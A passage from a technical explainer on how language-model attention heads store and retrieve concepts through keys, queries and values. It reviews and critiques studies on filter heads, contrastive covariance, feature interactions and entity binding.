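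Dinh and colleagues set the keys of these keywords to zero in one to four selected heads, or in all heads for OLMo 2. As a control, they zeroed the keys of an equal number of other tokens chosen at random. In most models, removing the keywords' keys reduced word-for-word recall more than removing random keys did. In OLMo 2, removing the keywords' keys reduced recall sharply, while removing random keys hardly changed it. In the two Llama 2 models, removing the keywords' keys caused no clear extra loss. Dinh and colleagues attribute this to Llama 2's small vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens compared with about 128,000 in Llama 3.1, but they do not test this explanation.

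Setting a token's key to zero also does not prevent attention to that token, contrary to what they assume. A zero key gives a score of 0, whereas blocking attention requires a score of minus infinity. If a keyword and nine other tokens all have a score of −2, the keyword gets 10% of the attention. Setting its key to zero raises this to about 45%, and its value still contributes to the head's output. The intervention may therefore have reduced attention to some keywords and increased it to others.

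The random control matches the number of words but not their type. Random tokens include many common words such as "the", while the keywords are mostly names and rare nouns. Dinh and colleagues also chose their keywords by the size of the words' key entries, so setting these keys to zero may change the scores more than doing the same to the keys of average words. A better control would use other rare nouns from the same passage with key vectors of similar length.

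They also report that in each model, one dimension of the keys responds most strongly to keywords, and suggest that it may store contextual memory. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same dimension ranked first for all ten books. But the ranking averages the key entries of keywords without comparing them with those of other words, so a dimension with large entries for every word would also rank first. The size of a dimension's entries is also partly arbitrary, as explained earlier.

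Even with better controls, the experiment could not distinguish between the two views, because recall should suffer whether keywords' keys serve only as addresses or carry content that the model uses.

### Heads that read a concept from the keys

The clearest test of the address view comes from a model that reads images. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of panels, each panel containing a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They ran the model on pairs of prompts, each with an image and a question, and copied queries, keys or values from one run into the other. They designed the pairs so that each kind of information that a copy might transfer would lead the model to answer with a different letter.

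Suppose the star is in panel 2 of the original image and in panel 5 of the other one. At the word "star" in the question, Gandikota and colleagues had eight chosen heads use the other image's keys. If these keys carry the star's location, the model should now answer with the letter in panel 5 of the original image. It gave that letter in 83.1% of cases. When they instead replaced the queries of eight chosen heads, the model answered for the shape named in the other question in 81.0% of cases.

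They then replaced the values that 16 heads, including most of those chosen for the key and query swaps, read from the image. The answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases. Gandikota and colleagues infer that these heads take only the selected panel's location from the values, and that location is the same in both images. The values may still contain the shape or the letter, but these heads do not seem to use it for this task. They work like the head described earlier whose values contain only positions. The keys contain the concept "this panel has a star", and the output indicates where the matching panel is.

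This test avoids the main ambiguity of the key swap by Dinh and colleagues, because the model gave the specific answer predicted from the new keys rather than just failing. The researchers selected the heads using separate examples and tested them on 500 new pairs. The percentages describe heads chosen for their strong effect in an artificial task, so they don't show how common such heads are.

In the next step, the model uses values to move the location from the word "star" to the colon after which it writes the answer. Gandikota and colleagues found 16 other heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, that do this. When they replaced the values these heads read and left the queries and keys unchanged, the model switched in 87.5% of cases to the panel selected in the other run. So the information about which panel to read first affects the answer through the keys of the image tokens, and then through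 values, mainly the value of the word "star".

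## Concepts in the match between queries and keys

In the panel task, the key of an image token mattered because the query at the word "star" read the shape from it. A direction in a head's keys affects attention only if some query has a component along it, so the keys alone can't tell us which concepts a head uses to decide where to attend. We have to study both sides of the dot product:

q_t · k_i = x_tᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_i

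This expression is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each residual vector when the other stays fixed. If x_t contains features with directions d_a and strengths f_a, and x_i contains features with directions d_b and strengths g_b, then

q_t · k_i = Σ_a Σ_b f_a g_b (d_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_b)

The number in brackets measures how well query feature a matches key feature b in this head. Suppose the key feature is "this token names a fruit", and the number is 6 for the query feature "the question asks for a fruit" and 0 for "the question asks for a vehicle". With all strengths at 1, the first query feature adds 6 to a fruit token's dot product and the second adds nothing, although the token's key is the same in both cases. These numbers, unlike the distances between keys, do not change when we re-mix the coordinates of keys and queries, because W_Qᵀ W_K stays the same.

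### Filter heads

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, studied such a match in Llama-70B, a language model with 80 layers. They gave the model a list of items and asked it to pick, for example, the fruit. At the last token before the answer, some heads in the middle layers, which they call filter heads, attended mainly to the item in the requested category.

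To find out what the queries contain, they took a head's query from a prompt that asks for a fruit and put it into a prompt that asks for a vehicle from a different list. The head moved its attention from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list. Replacing one head's query was often not enough to change the answer, because other heads compensated, so they trained a mask to select a small set of heads. When they replaced the queries of 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total, the model ranked the fruit above all other items in the list in 86.3% of cases. Replacing the queries of these heads also worked for some other properties, although the heads were selected only on object categories.

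| Property in the question | Model chose the item that fits the transplanted query |
|---|---|
| Object category | 86.3% |
| Person's profession | 83.6% |
| Landmark's country | 57.6% |
| Person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Word that rhymes | 4.1% |

The transplant still worked in about 80% of cases when the original list contained no item of the requested category, which suggests that the query carried the category rather than the answer to its original prompt. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" produced a query for items in either category, and this worked in 65% of cases.

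To test the keys, Sen Sharma and colleagues kept the transplanted fruit query and also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item in the same list. The model then chose the unrelated item in 432 of 552 cases (78.3%). The heads therefore read the category from the key. Because the values stayed in place, later layers probably used the unrelated item's own value to determine which item to name.

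The model also needs these heads for this task. When Sen Sharma and colleagues let the last token read only the first token of the prompt through the filter heads, accuracy fell from 100% to 22.5%. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads left accuracy at 99.6%. For counting the items in a category, a similar test lowered accuracy only to 89.8%, so the model must have another way to count them.

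All of this holds when the question comes after the list. When the question came first, transplanting queries had almost no effect. With that order, the model can check each item as it reads it and mark those that match. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues gave one item the residual vectors, in every layer, from a prompt where it satisfies the question, and gave the other items vectors from prompts where they do not. They also replaced the state of the last two tokens at one layer, and when that layer was early or in the middle, the model consistently chose the marked item. So the same task can depend on "fruit" in the keys or on a mark that means only "this item matches the question". Because the replacement covered the whole residual vector, we can't tell whether the mark reaches the last token through keys or through values.

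Filter heads also provide a probe that needs no training. To classify an object with residual vector h, we collect one query for each category from a filter head and choose the category whose query has the largest dot product with W_K h. Sen Sharma and colleagues report high accuracy on 238 objects in 16 categories. Unlike a trained probe, this one can use only directions that the head's queries use.

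### Contrastive covariance

Lee and colleagues developed a way to find the directions behind such a match, which works as follows:

1. For each query, choose one key that matches it on the concept and one that does not, keeping everything else as similar as possible.
2. Average the matrix q kᵀ over the matching pairs to get C⁺, and over the other pairs to get C⁻.
3. Subtract the second from the first: ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻.
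4. Apply a singular value decomposition, ΔC = U Σ Vᵀ. It pairs each direction in query space (a column of U) with a direction in key space (a column of V) and gives the pair a size.

They estimate a concept's rank as the number of pairs needed to account for 99% of the sum of squared entries in ΔC. The paired directions form what they call a QK subspace.

Suppose the first coordinate of a head's queries and keys is +1 for fruits and −1 for vehicles, and the second is +1 for red and −1 for blue. A query (a, b) has the matching key (a, b) and the mismatching key (−a, b), which differs only in category. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, C⁺ has 1 and 1 on its diagonal, C⁻ has −1 and 1, and the other entries are zero. The only nonzero entry of C⁺ − C⁻ is the 2 in the top left corner. The head also matches on colour, but colour contributes equally to C⁺ and C⁻, so it cancels.

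ΔC can be nonzero even when a match does not raise the score. If the query is (a, 0) and the key is (0, a), the concept is in both vectors and ΔC again has rank 1, but every dot product is zero. The sum of ΔC's diagonal shows whether a match raises the score on average, because it equals the average difference in dot product between matching and mismatching pairs. The sum is 2 in the first example and 0 in this one.

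The decomposition also depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates for the keys and queries. Changing the coordinates leaves the exact rank and the diagonal sum unchanged but changes the sizes of the paired directions, so reaching 99% may take two pairs in one coordinate system and three in another.

### A task with known answers

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads trained on an artificial task. Each input has 16 tokens, and each token contains two codes, z₁ and z₂, and one of ten labels. A separate token, the selector, contains the same two codes as one of the 16, but encoded in different directions, and the head must output the matching token's label. In one version the codes are lists of random signs, and in another they are random continuous numbers.

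For the first code, the method should give

ΔC = W_Q B₁ (E[z zᵀ] − E[z z′ᵀ]) A₁ᵀ W_Kᵀ

Here A₁ and B₁ place the code in the ordinary tokens and in the selector, z is the selector's code, z′ is a mismatching code, and E is an average. Three signs give eight possible codes. If we draw z′ at random from the other seven, it averages to −z/7, so the part in brackets is 8/7 times the identity matrix. ΔC then has rank 3 if the head's queries and keys both keep all three signs. Lee and colleagues assume in their derivation that the keys do not contain the label, but the result holds without this assumption because the label is unrelated to the query and would cancel. For the same reason, the method cannot detect a concept that the keys contain but that is unrelated to the queries.

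The trained heads had 8 or 16 dimensions. When the two codes together needed fewer dimensions than the head had, the method recovered the correct rank of each. Lee and colleagues then swapped the parts of two tokens' keys that lie in the recovered subspaces. Swapping both codes moved all the attention from the correct token to the other one, while swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less of it.

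The method failed when the codes needed more dimensions than the head had, such as two six-sign codes in an eight-dimensional head. The head stores both codes in overlapping directions, so the first code in the query also affects how well the second code in the key matches. With codes made of signs, such heads still solved the task with 99% accuracy. A head only has to give the right token a higher score than 15 others, so some interference doesn't prevent it from solving the task. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a head keeps its concepts in separate subspaces, and an experimenter who tries to change one concept may also change the other.

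### Categories, order and word identity in language models

Lee and colleagues first studied filter heads in Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote 2,000 prompts that each listed items from several categories and requested one category, then selected the three heads that attended most selectively to items in the requested category. For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), they contrasted the keys of items in the requested category with those of all other items. All five contrasts had rank 1.

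This result says little about how many dimensions a category takes up, because the design makes a rank of 1 almost inevitable. All the queries in the "fruit" contrast ask for fruit. If their average is q̄, and their variation around it is unrelated to the keys, then

ΔC = q̄ (k̄_fruit − k̄_other)ᵀ

where k̄ denotes an average key. A matrix of this form has rank 1 whatever the model does. The key direction is simply the difference between the average key of a fruit and the average key of everything else, even if fruits also differ from other items in several further directions that the head reads.

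The swaps are more informative. In 1,000 new prompts, Lee and colleagues exchanged the key of a correct item with that of an item outside the requested category, but only within the subspace spanned by the five directions. This moved much more attention from the correct item to the other one than an exchange in a random five-dimensional subspace did. It did not move all the attention, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the head also uses features outside the subspace. The random control is weak, because five random dimensions out of 128 contain on average only 4% of a key's squared length. A comparison with swaps along the five directions in which the keys vary most would be a harder test.

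Another set of prompts places nine objects in lettered boxes (for example, "the jam is in box Z") and asks which box contains the jam. An attention head can find the right letter by the object's position in the list or by its name. The contrast for position usually had rank 2 or 3, and the contrast for name usually had rank 9 or 10.

These ranks are more informative than those for categories, because the queries now vary. With nine places in the list, the average queries and keys could produce a rank of up to 8 for order, so a rank of 2 or 3 means that the head compresses order into a few dimensions. The rank for word identity is close to the number of objects in a prompt, but the method does not seem to be merely counting them, because Lee and colleagues report that the ranks level off once the contrast includes enough objects.

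Swapping either subspace between the correct box label and another label moved some of the attention, swapping both moved most of it, and swapping random subspaces had a negligible effect. Lee and colleagues tested the order subspace with questions about objects they had not asked about when building the contrast, so the subspace is not tied to one object's name. They also ran the category and box experiments on Qwen 3 4B, but the ranks given here are for Llama.

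### Splitting a score among features

The paired directions can also be used to divide a single attention score. Lee and colleagues project the query onto the order subspace, then project what is left onto the word-identity subspace, and keep the remainder:

q = q_order + q_word + q_rest

The score is linear in the query, so the dot products of these three parts with a key, each divided by √d_head, add up to the original score.

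When the subspaces overlap, the result depends on which one we remove first. Suppose the query is (1, 1), the key is (2, 1), the order direction is (1, 0) and the word direction is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 3, and it divides as follows.

| Removed first | Order | Word identity | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 2.00 | 1.60 | −0.60 |
| Word identity | 0.32 | 2.80 | −0.12 |

Lee and colleagues remove order first because its subspace has fewer dimensions. In their example prompt, word identity contributes more than order, though they note that this may be because the word-identity subspace is larger. Splitting the score also reveals partial mistakes that the final attention weights can hide. The order part added to the score of one wrong box, and the word part added to the score of another.

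Part of each score remains unexplained, and Lee and colleagues do not report its average size. Size alone would not show how good the explanation is, because an unexplained 5 added to every token's score leaves the attention weights unchanged, while an unexplained 2 added to one token's score multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 7. A useful summary would measure how much of the variation in scores between tokens each part explains.

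### Methods that need no labelled pairs

Contrastive covariance requires the experimenter to know which concept to look for. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) start instead from sparse autoencoders they trained on the residual stream of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They write each residual vector as a sum of dictionary features, a bias and an error, and multiply out the score as in the double sum above. If 50 features are active at each of the two tokens, this gives 2,500 feature pairs. They sort the pairs' terms by size and label them with descriptions of the features. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used dictionary features to analyse attention scores.

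One of their prompts reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". They traced the heads that carry "Sally" forward and found that part of the match between queries and keys came from features for the name of an aunt or uncle. They then removed these features from the keys of a chosen set of heads, roughly 3–10% of the total, and left the values unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead, because the heads no longer attended to "Sally" even though the values still contained the name.

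The multiplied-out score also contains terms for the query's bias, which *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out in full. A key feature that matches this bias attracts attention from every token, regardless of the token's content. In a similar prompt about an "Aunt Mary Sue", the bias interacted with features for names, so these heads seem to have a general tendency to attend to names. Of the key features, those that match the bias come closest to affecting attention on their own, although their effect still depends on the head's weights.

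In another case, the concept seems to arise only in the match. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" Some heads attended from "yellow" to "banana", and others attended from "red" to "banana" when the question said red. The pair of banana and yellow features raised the scores of the first group and lowered those of the second, and the pair of banana and red features did the reverse. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no. On this account, the heads compute whether the statement is true by comparing the query at "yellow" with the key at "banana", so neither has to contain that fact, and then write the result into the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one,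 but they found no clear evidence of this.

These explanations depend on how well the autoencoders represent the residual stream. For one multiple-choice question, error terms prevented Kamath and colleagues from tracing how the model recognised the correct option. The explanations also cover individual scores but not the competition between tokens, so the researchers still have to look by hand for features that push attention away from other positions. With rotary encoding, the score also depends on position, which the residual stream features do not capture.

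Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derived general rules from pairs of features in GPT-2 small. They trained an autoencoder on the output of each head and looked for the pairs of input features that activate each output feature. A pair forms a rule if the query feature matches the key feature and the key feature promotes the output feature through the value. For example, one output feature in the first layer activates when the current token is "then" and an earlier token is "If".

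For each output feature, researchers ranked up to 10,000 rules, each pairing a key feature with a query feature. They tested the rules on texts where the output feature was strongly active and on random texts where it was inactive. About 100 rules described most features well, though the later layers were harder to describe. The test is fairly easy because it leaves out weakly active cases, where a rule is most likely to be wrong.

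Some rules depend on what is absent. One output feature responds to "://" followed by "com", but much less if "twitter" appears earlier in the text, because the key of "twitter" draws attention away from "://". Such a distractor works through the softmax, so looking only at the key of "://" would not reveal it. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect in the first layer by putting one to four copies of a distracting word in front of suitable texts. The output feature became weaker with each copy. They are unclear about how common such distractors are, giving the share of features as over a quarter in one place, over a third in another and a majority elsewhere.

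Their rules also assume that one feature at each token is enough, and that the same key feature both attracts attention and determines the output. The second assumption fails for a head that always attends to the previous token, because position determines the attention while the token's meaning determines the output.

Bilinear sparse dictionary learning trains new dictionaries for the match itself, one for queries and one for keys, to reproduce the attention weights instead of the vectors. A second stage, which Lee and colleagues describe as learning a sparse mask in QK space, learns which pairs of entries it can remove without changing those weights much. Two dictionaries of 2,000 entries each have 4 million possible pairs, too many to read without the mask. Unlike the key autoencoders by Ma and colleagues, this method doesn't use capacity on parts of the key that don't affect its match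 with any query. But it learns from the queries and texts in its training data, so it may discard a pair that matters only for rare queries.

Other methods start from the weights alone. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, applied the singular value decomposition to W_Qᵀ W_K. They found that early layers in many vision transformers attend more to similar tokens, while later layers attend increasingly to dissimilar ones. This decomposition does not depend on the arbitrary coordinates of keys, but its directions must be perpendicular, and a model's features need not be. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that the singular vectors and features of a small model aligned during training. After they aligned, only one singular direction contributed significantly to the difference in scores when the input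 contained only one pair of features.

The evidence from larger models is more limited. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) automatically labelled the top three singular directions of every head in Llama 3.2-1B and found that one head can have several interpretations. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) tested 2,160 combinations of prompt, head and pair, and examined in detail the one with the clearest response. Removing the query side of that pair shifted the head's attention to the first token. This shows that such a pair can control attention, but not how often pairs do, because the case was chosen for its clear response.

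### The experimenter's choice of contrast

Contrastive covariance starts from pairs that a person has labelled, so one could object that the person defines the feature and the method merely returns it. If the "fruit" contrast compares fruits with animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, the direction it finds might represent "solid food" or "plant". Adding bread and vegetables to the non-fruit items could change the direction, even though the model would be the same.

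Lee and colleagues accept that a feature defined by people may not be the unit the model uses. For example, in their artificial task, a head with enough dimensions handled each coordinate of a continuous code separately. But the contrast returned the whole code as one subspace, because the experimenters had defined it as one variable.

The swaps are the best reply to the objection. If exchanging the "fruit" part of two keys moves attention as predicted, the head uses something in that subspace, whatever we call it. This is enough to show that the model uses information about fruit in its keys, because we supply the concept when we ask that question, but not that the model has a separate feature for fruit. To show that, the swaps should also work on contrasts that weren't used to find the subspace. For instance, the head should attend more to apples than to bread when the question is about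 fruit, and exchanging the subspace between the two should reverse this.

Methods without labelled pairs also depend on human choices. The size of a dictionary affects which features it contains, and people or other models still have to name them. Lee and colleagues also point out that several components may all make a head attend to the same token, so we can't tell them apart by their effect. The two approaches could check each other. We could take the filter heads of one model, calculate which dictionary features account for the difference in score between fruits and other items, and compare those features' key directions with the direction from the contrast. If a few features reproduce the contrast direction, the experimenter's concept is close to a unit in the independently learned dictionary. If it takes hundreds, the contrast has probably averaged over many smaller distinctions.

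## Concepts held by the pairing of a key with a value

A head compares its query with a token's key but reads that token's value, so the cache also contains information in which value goes with which key. If one text gives Alice the red box and Bob the blue one, and another does the reverse, both texts contain the same people and colours. A model can answer questions about who has which box only if it tracks which colour goes with which person. Researchers call this binding. A concept lies in the pairing if two texts can have the same set of keys and the same set of values but differ in that concept.

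### Same keys, same values, different facts

A token's key and value are both computed from its residual vector. For the key to contain "Alice" and the value "red", that vector must contain both. The vector at the token "red" could contain both if an earlier head has copied "Alice" into it. Suppose that at the two colour tokens the keys contain only the owner and the values only the colour, with Alice = (1, 0), Bob = (0, 1), red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1).

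The outer product v kᵀ of a value and a key is a matrix with the entry v_a k_b in row a and column b. Adding the outer products of both tokens gives a different matrix for each text:

| Text | Sum of v kᵀ | Sum times the query (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice red, Bob blue | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the identity matrix | (1, 0), red |
| Alice blue, Bob red | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), the exchange matrix | (0, 1), blue |

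The query (1, 0) matches Alice's key, so multiplying the query by each matrix gives the colour of Alice's box. The keys sum to (1, 1) in both texts, and so do the values.

An experiment on this has to vary the order of the sentences. If Alice always comes first, the value at the first colour token is enough to determine the colour of her box, so a probe on the values alone will seem to find the relation there. If the owners and the colours each appear in both orders, neither the keys nor the values are enough on their own, even when the probe is given their positions. Alice's box is red if "Alice comes first" and "red comes first" are both true or both false. With true coded as +1 and false as −1, this is the product of the two signs, which the bilinear probe could read and the linear one could not.

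The example also assumes that the keys contain nothing about colour. In a real model, the key at "red" may well contain both "Alice" and "red", in which case the keys alone determine who owns what. The pairing is therefore rarely the only place where the relation is present, and it is more useful to ask whether the model uses the owner in the key to find the colour in the value.

### The memory of linear attention

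In some models the sum of outer products is literally what the layer stores. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, show this by removing the softmax from attention. The output is then

Σ_i v_i (k_i · q) = (Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ) q

The model can add v kᵀ to a matrix at each token, then discard the key and value. Linear attention does this, usually with some normalisation and after passing keys and queries through a fixed function. Its memory stays the same size however long the text is.

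In such a model, we can't locate a fact in particular keys or values after the model has read the text, because different pairs can produce the same matrix. The keys (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), each paired with an identical value, also produce the identity matrix. A softmax model stores each pair separately. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025) accordingly calls the matrix "fast weight memory" and the stored pairs "key-value memory".

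The two memories also differ in capacity. Schlag and colleagues point out that linear attention retrieves without interference only if the keys are perpendicular, and a d-dimensional space has room for only d such keys. Suppose we add Carol, with the key (0.6, 0.8) and a green box. The query (1, 0) now retrieves red plus 0.6 times green, and a longer query scales both parts equally. With softmax attention, the same query gives Alice's pair about 45% of the weight, but the query (20, 0) gives it more than 99%. A softmax head can therefore separate many more pairs than its keys have dimensions.

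Facts that change are a further difficulty for the linear memory. If Alice swaps her red box for a blue one, adding the new pair makes the query for Alice return red plus blue. Schlag and colleagues therefore use the delta rule, which first looks up the value W k that the matrix W already returns for the key, and then writes only the difference:

W_new = W + β (v − W k) kᵀ

Applying the rule with β = 1, Alice's key and the value for blue changes the identity matrix to one with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The new matrix returns blue for Alice and still returns blue for Bob. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains that the rule changes nothing if the memory already returns the right value. A standard transformer can't rewrite its cache like this, so it keeps the old pair and has to give the new one more attention.

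### Tags shared by a name and its attribute

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA 30B contexts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked for each person's city. They propose that the model adds one tag, called a binding ID, to the vectors of "Alice" and "France" and another to those of "Bob" and "Thailand", and that it answers by finding the country with the same tag as the person. This is less direct than copying "Alice" into the token "France", which would be the simplest way to bind the two.

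In one experiment, researchers recorded a token's residual vectors at every layer and inserted them into another context. When they replaced the vectors of "France" with those of a country from a different context, the model associated Alice with the new country. The new vectors came from a text about someone else, so the country's vectors do not seem to contain the person's name. Changing the positions that rotary encoding gives the people or the countries had little effect, so the tag that links a person to a country is not just a token's position.

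Feng and Steinhardt then estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many contexts, and added or subtracted it to swap the tags. The table shows the accuracy for the original pairing over 100 contexts, corrected for the model's general preference for some answers.

| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
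| The countries' | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The people's | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Guessing between the two countries would give a score of about 0.5, so scores near zero suggest that the model consistently chose the other country. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairing, and accuracy recovered. Random vectors had almost no effect, and accuracy was at least 0.97. Feng and Steinhardt found the same mechanism in all sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models, but they also found one question-answering task where the model binds items directly, without such tags.

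With tags, the model needs two lookups. At "Alice", the key would have to contain her name and the value her tag. At "France", the key would have to contain the tag and the value the country. This is an inference from how attention works. Feng and Steinhardt changed whole residual vectors, which changed the keys and values together, so their experiments don't show what each contains separately.

### Addresses and payloads

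*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar sequence of lookups through Llama-3-70B. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The model seems to label each character, container and drink by whether it came first or second in the story. The paper calls these labels ordering IDs.

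In what they call a lookback, the model copies a piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to the information that the model will need, which they call the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. The pointer forms the query and the address forms the key, so the later token attends to the earlier one and receives the payload through its value. In these stories, the model performs two such lookups at the token of a drink:

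| Lookup | Address (key) | Payload (value) |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | ordering IDs of the character and the container | ordering ID of the drink |
| Answer | ordering ID of the drink | the drink itself |

Suppose Bob's beer comes first in the story and Carla's coffee second, and the answer is "coffee". Prakash and colleagues took the residual vector of the last token from a similar story with new drinks, where the answer, "tea", came first. When this vector replaced the last token's vector in Bob and Carla's story at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". "Beer" is not the answer to either story, so the vector must have carried a pointer to the first drink rather than the word "tea". After layer 56, the same replacement produced "tea" in all 80 test cases. The model therefore seems to fetch the drink's name between layers 52 and 56.

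To find the address, they reversed the order of the story's two sentences and took the vectors of "beer" and "coffee" from that version, where the words were the same but their ordering IDs had changed. When these vectors replaced the originals in layers 33 to 38, the model gave the other drink. This confirms that the drink's residual vector contains what the binding lookup needs, but the replacement changed the address and the payload together. Assigning the address to the key and the payload to the value is based on the equations of attention, not on a separate test.

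### More than one address for the same item

Prakash and colleagues used stories with only two characters. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". They ran two tasks on all nine models and ten tasks on two of them. As the lists grew, a group's position in the list was no longer enough to explain which item the models retrieved.

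Suppose the list is Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In another prompt, the list is Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea, and the question is about Ann. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the last token's residual vector from the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer depends on what this vector contains:

- "Jam" if it points to the second group, which they call the positional mechanism.
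- "Ale" if it points to whatever goes with Ann, the lexical mechanism.
- "Pie" if it points directly to the token "pie", the reflexive mechanism.

In Gemma-2-2B, with 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20% of answers for the middle groups. Many other answers came from groups close to the expected one, so the model seems to represent middle positions only roughly.

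To test whether the copied vector contains a direct pointer or the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the first. Copying the vector at the layer before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The earlier vector therefore seems to contain a pointer, which fails when its target is missing from the prompt.

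They then fitted a formula that predicts how the model distributes probability over the groups by adding a contribution from each mechanism. The scores below measure how closely this prediction matches the actual distribution for groups of three items, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Contributions in the formula | Answer is first item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
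| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise that all three mechanisms together average 0.95, while exact position alone scores 0.44. This comparison overstates the case against position, because exact position puts all the probability on one group and scores worse than giving every group equal probability. Blurred position alone averages 0.76, though adding the other two mechanisms still clearly improves the prediction.

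The lexical mechanism resembles our example with Alice and red. If "ale" comes after "Ann", the key at "ale" can contain "Ann" and the value can contain "ale". This doesn't work when the answer comes before the cue, as in "Who loves ale?", because "Ann" cannot receive information from a later token. With the reflexive mechanism, the model can instead use the token "ale" to identify "Ann" as the answer, and then look for "Ann" directly. The results in the table fit this constraint, since leaving out the lexical contribution matters most when the answer is the last item in its group, and leaving out the reflexive contribution matters most when the answer is the first.

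The subspaces for order and word identity in the earlier box experiments also fit this picture, since a head could use either to find a box. The mix also changes with text length. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, the lexical contribution weakened and the model relied slightly more on position, which became less precise. However, they replaced the last token's residual vector in these experiments, so the results show what the model searches for but don't show how it divides the stored information between keys and values.

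### Recombining the model's internal states

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested that division directly. They studied 11 models of about 0.6 to 70 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families. Their 14 relational settings included family trees, comparisons of age or height, gene networks and equality between variables. A typical text is "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." The model must then answer a question such as "Who is Carol's grandmother?" Sufficiently large models usually succeeded, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

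In their "mosaic" experiments, the researchers record the internal states a model computes while reading each of several prompts, assemble parts of them into a new set, and hold that set fixed while the model answers a question. They ran each experiment 50 times with new names, first on residual vectors and then on keys and values.

One mosaic replaced the vectors of the first "Beth" in all layers with those of "Eve" from "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona." The model then named Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter, so Eve had taken Beth's place in the family. If Eve's vectors had contained "has mother Daisy", the model should have named Daisy as her mother. When asked who Alice's daughter is, the model split its probability between Beth and Eve, likely because the second "Beth" was still in the text.

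Qin and colleagues conclude that the model represents a role, such as "the person in the middle of this family", separately from the name of the person in it. Swapping the positions of the first two people, either in the rotary encoding or by recording their vectors at different places in the prompt, hardly changed the answers, so the role is not just a position in the text.

They propose that the residual vector at a name is approximately a sum:

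a(name, role) ≈ f(name) + g(role)

If a person's vector is the sum of a name part and a role part, subtracting the vector for a person in one role from the vector for the same person in another cancels the name and leaves the difference between the roles. Researchers computed this difference from one family and used it to exchange the roles of two people in another. In most of the settings and models, the model then answered as if the two people had changed places. This extends Feng and Steinhardt's additive tags to whole structures of relations.

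They also asked whether a role contains a person's full history, such as "granddaughter of the first person", or only the nearest link. They wrote a second prompt with the first relation changed from "has daughter" to "has mother", and put its vectors for the second relation and the last person into the original prompt. The models' answers mostly combined the original first relation with the second one, so the models seem to store the links separately and join them later. But some family-tree answers followed the second prompt, and the researchers don't yet know why.

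### Names in early keys and late values

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model that represents names and roles separately has to find Beth's role, move to her mother's role, and find the name that belongs to that role. Qin and colleagues predicted that the first step uses pairs with a name in the key and a role in the value, and that the last step uses pairs with a role in the key and a name in the value.

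One test of this removed names from parts of the cache by averaging each key and value over 100 versions of the text with different names. Averaging keeps whatever the versions share, including the roles. Two "mosaic" caches then combined original and averaged parts. One had original keys and averaged values in the early layers, and averaged keys and original values in the later layers. The other had the reverse arrangement.

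| Where names remain | Can the model still answer? |
|---|---|
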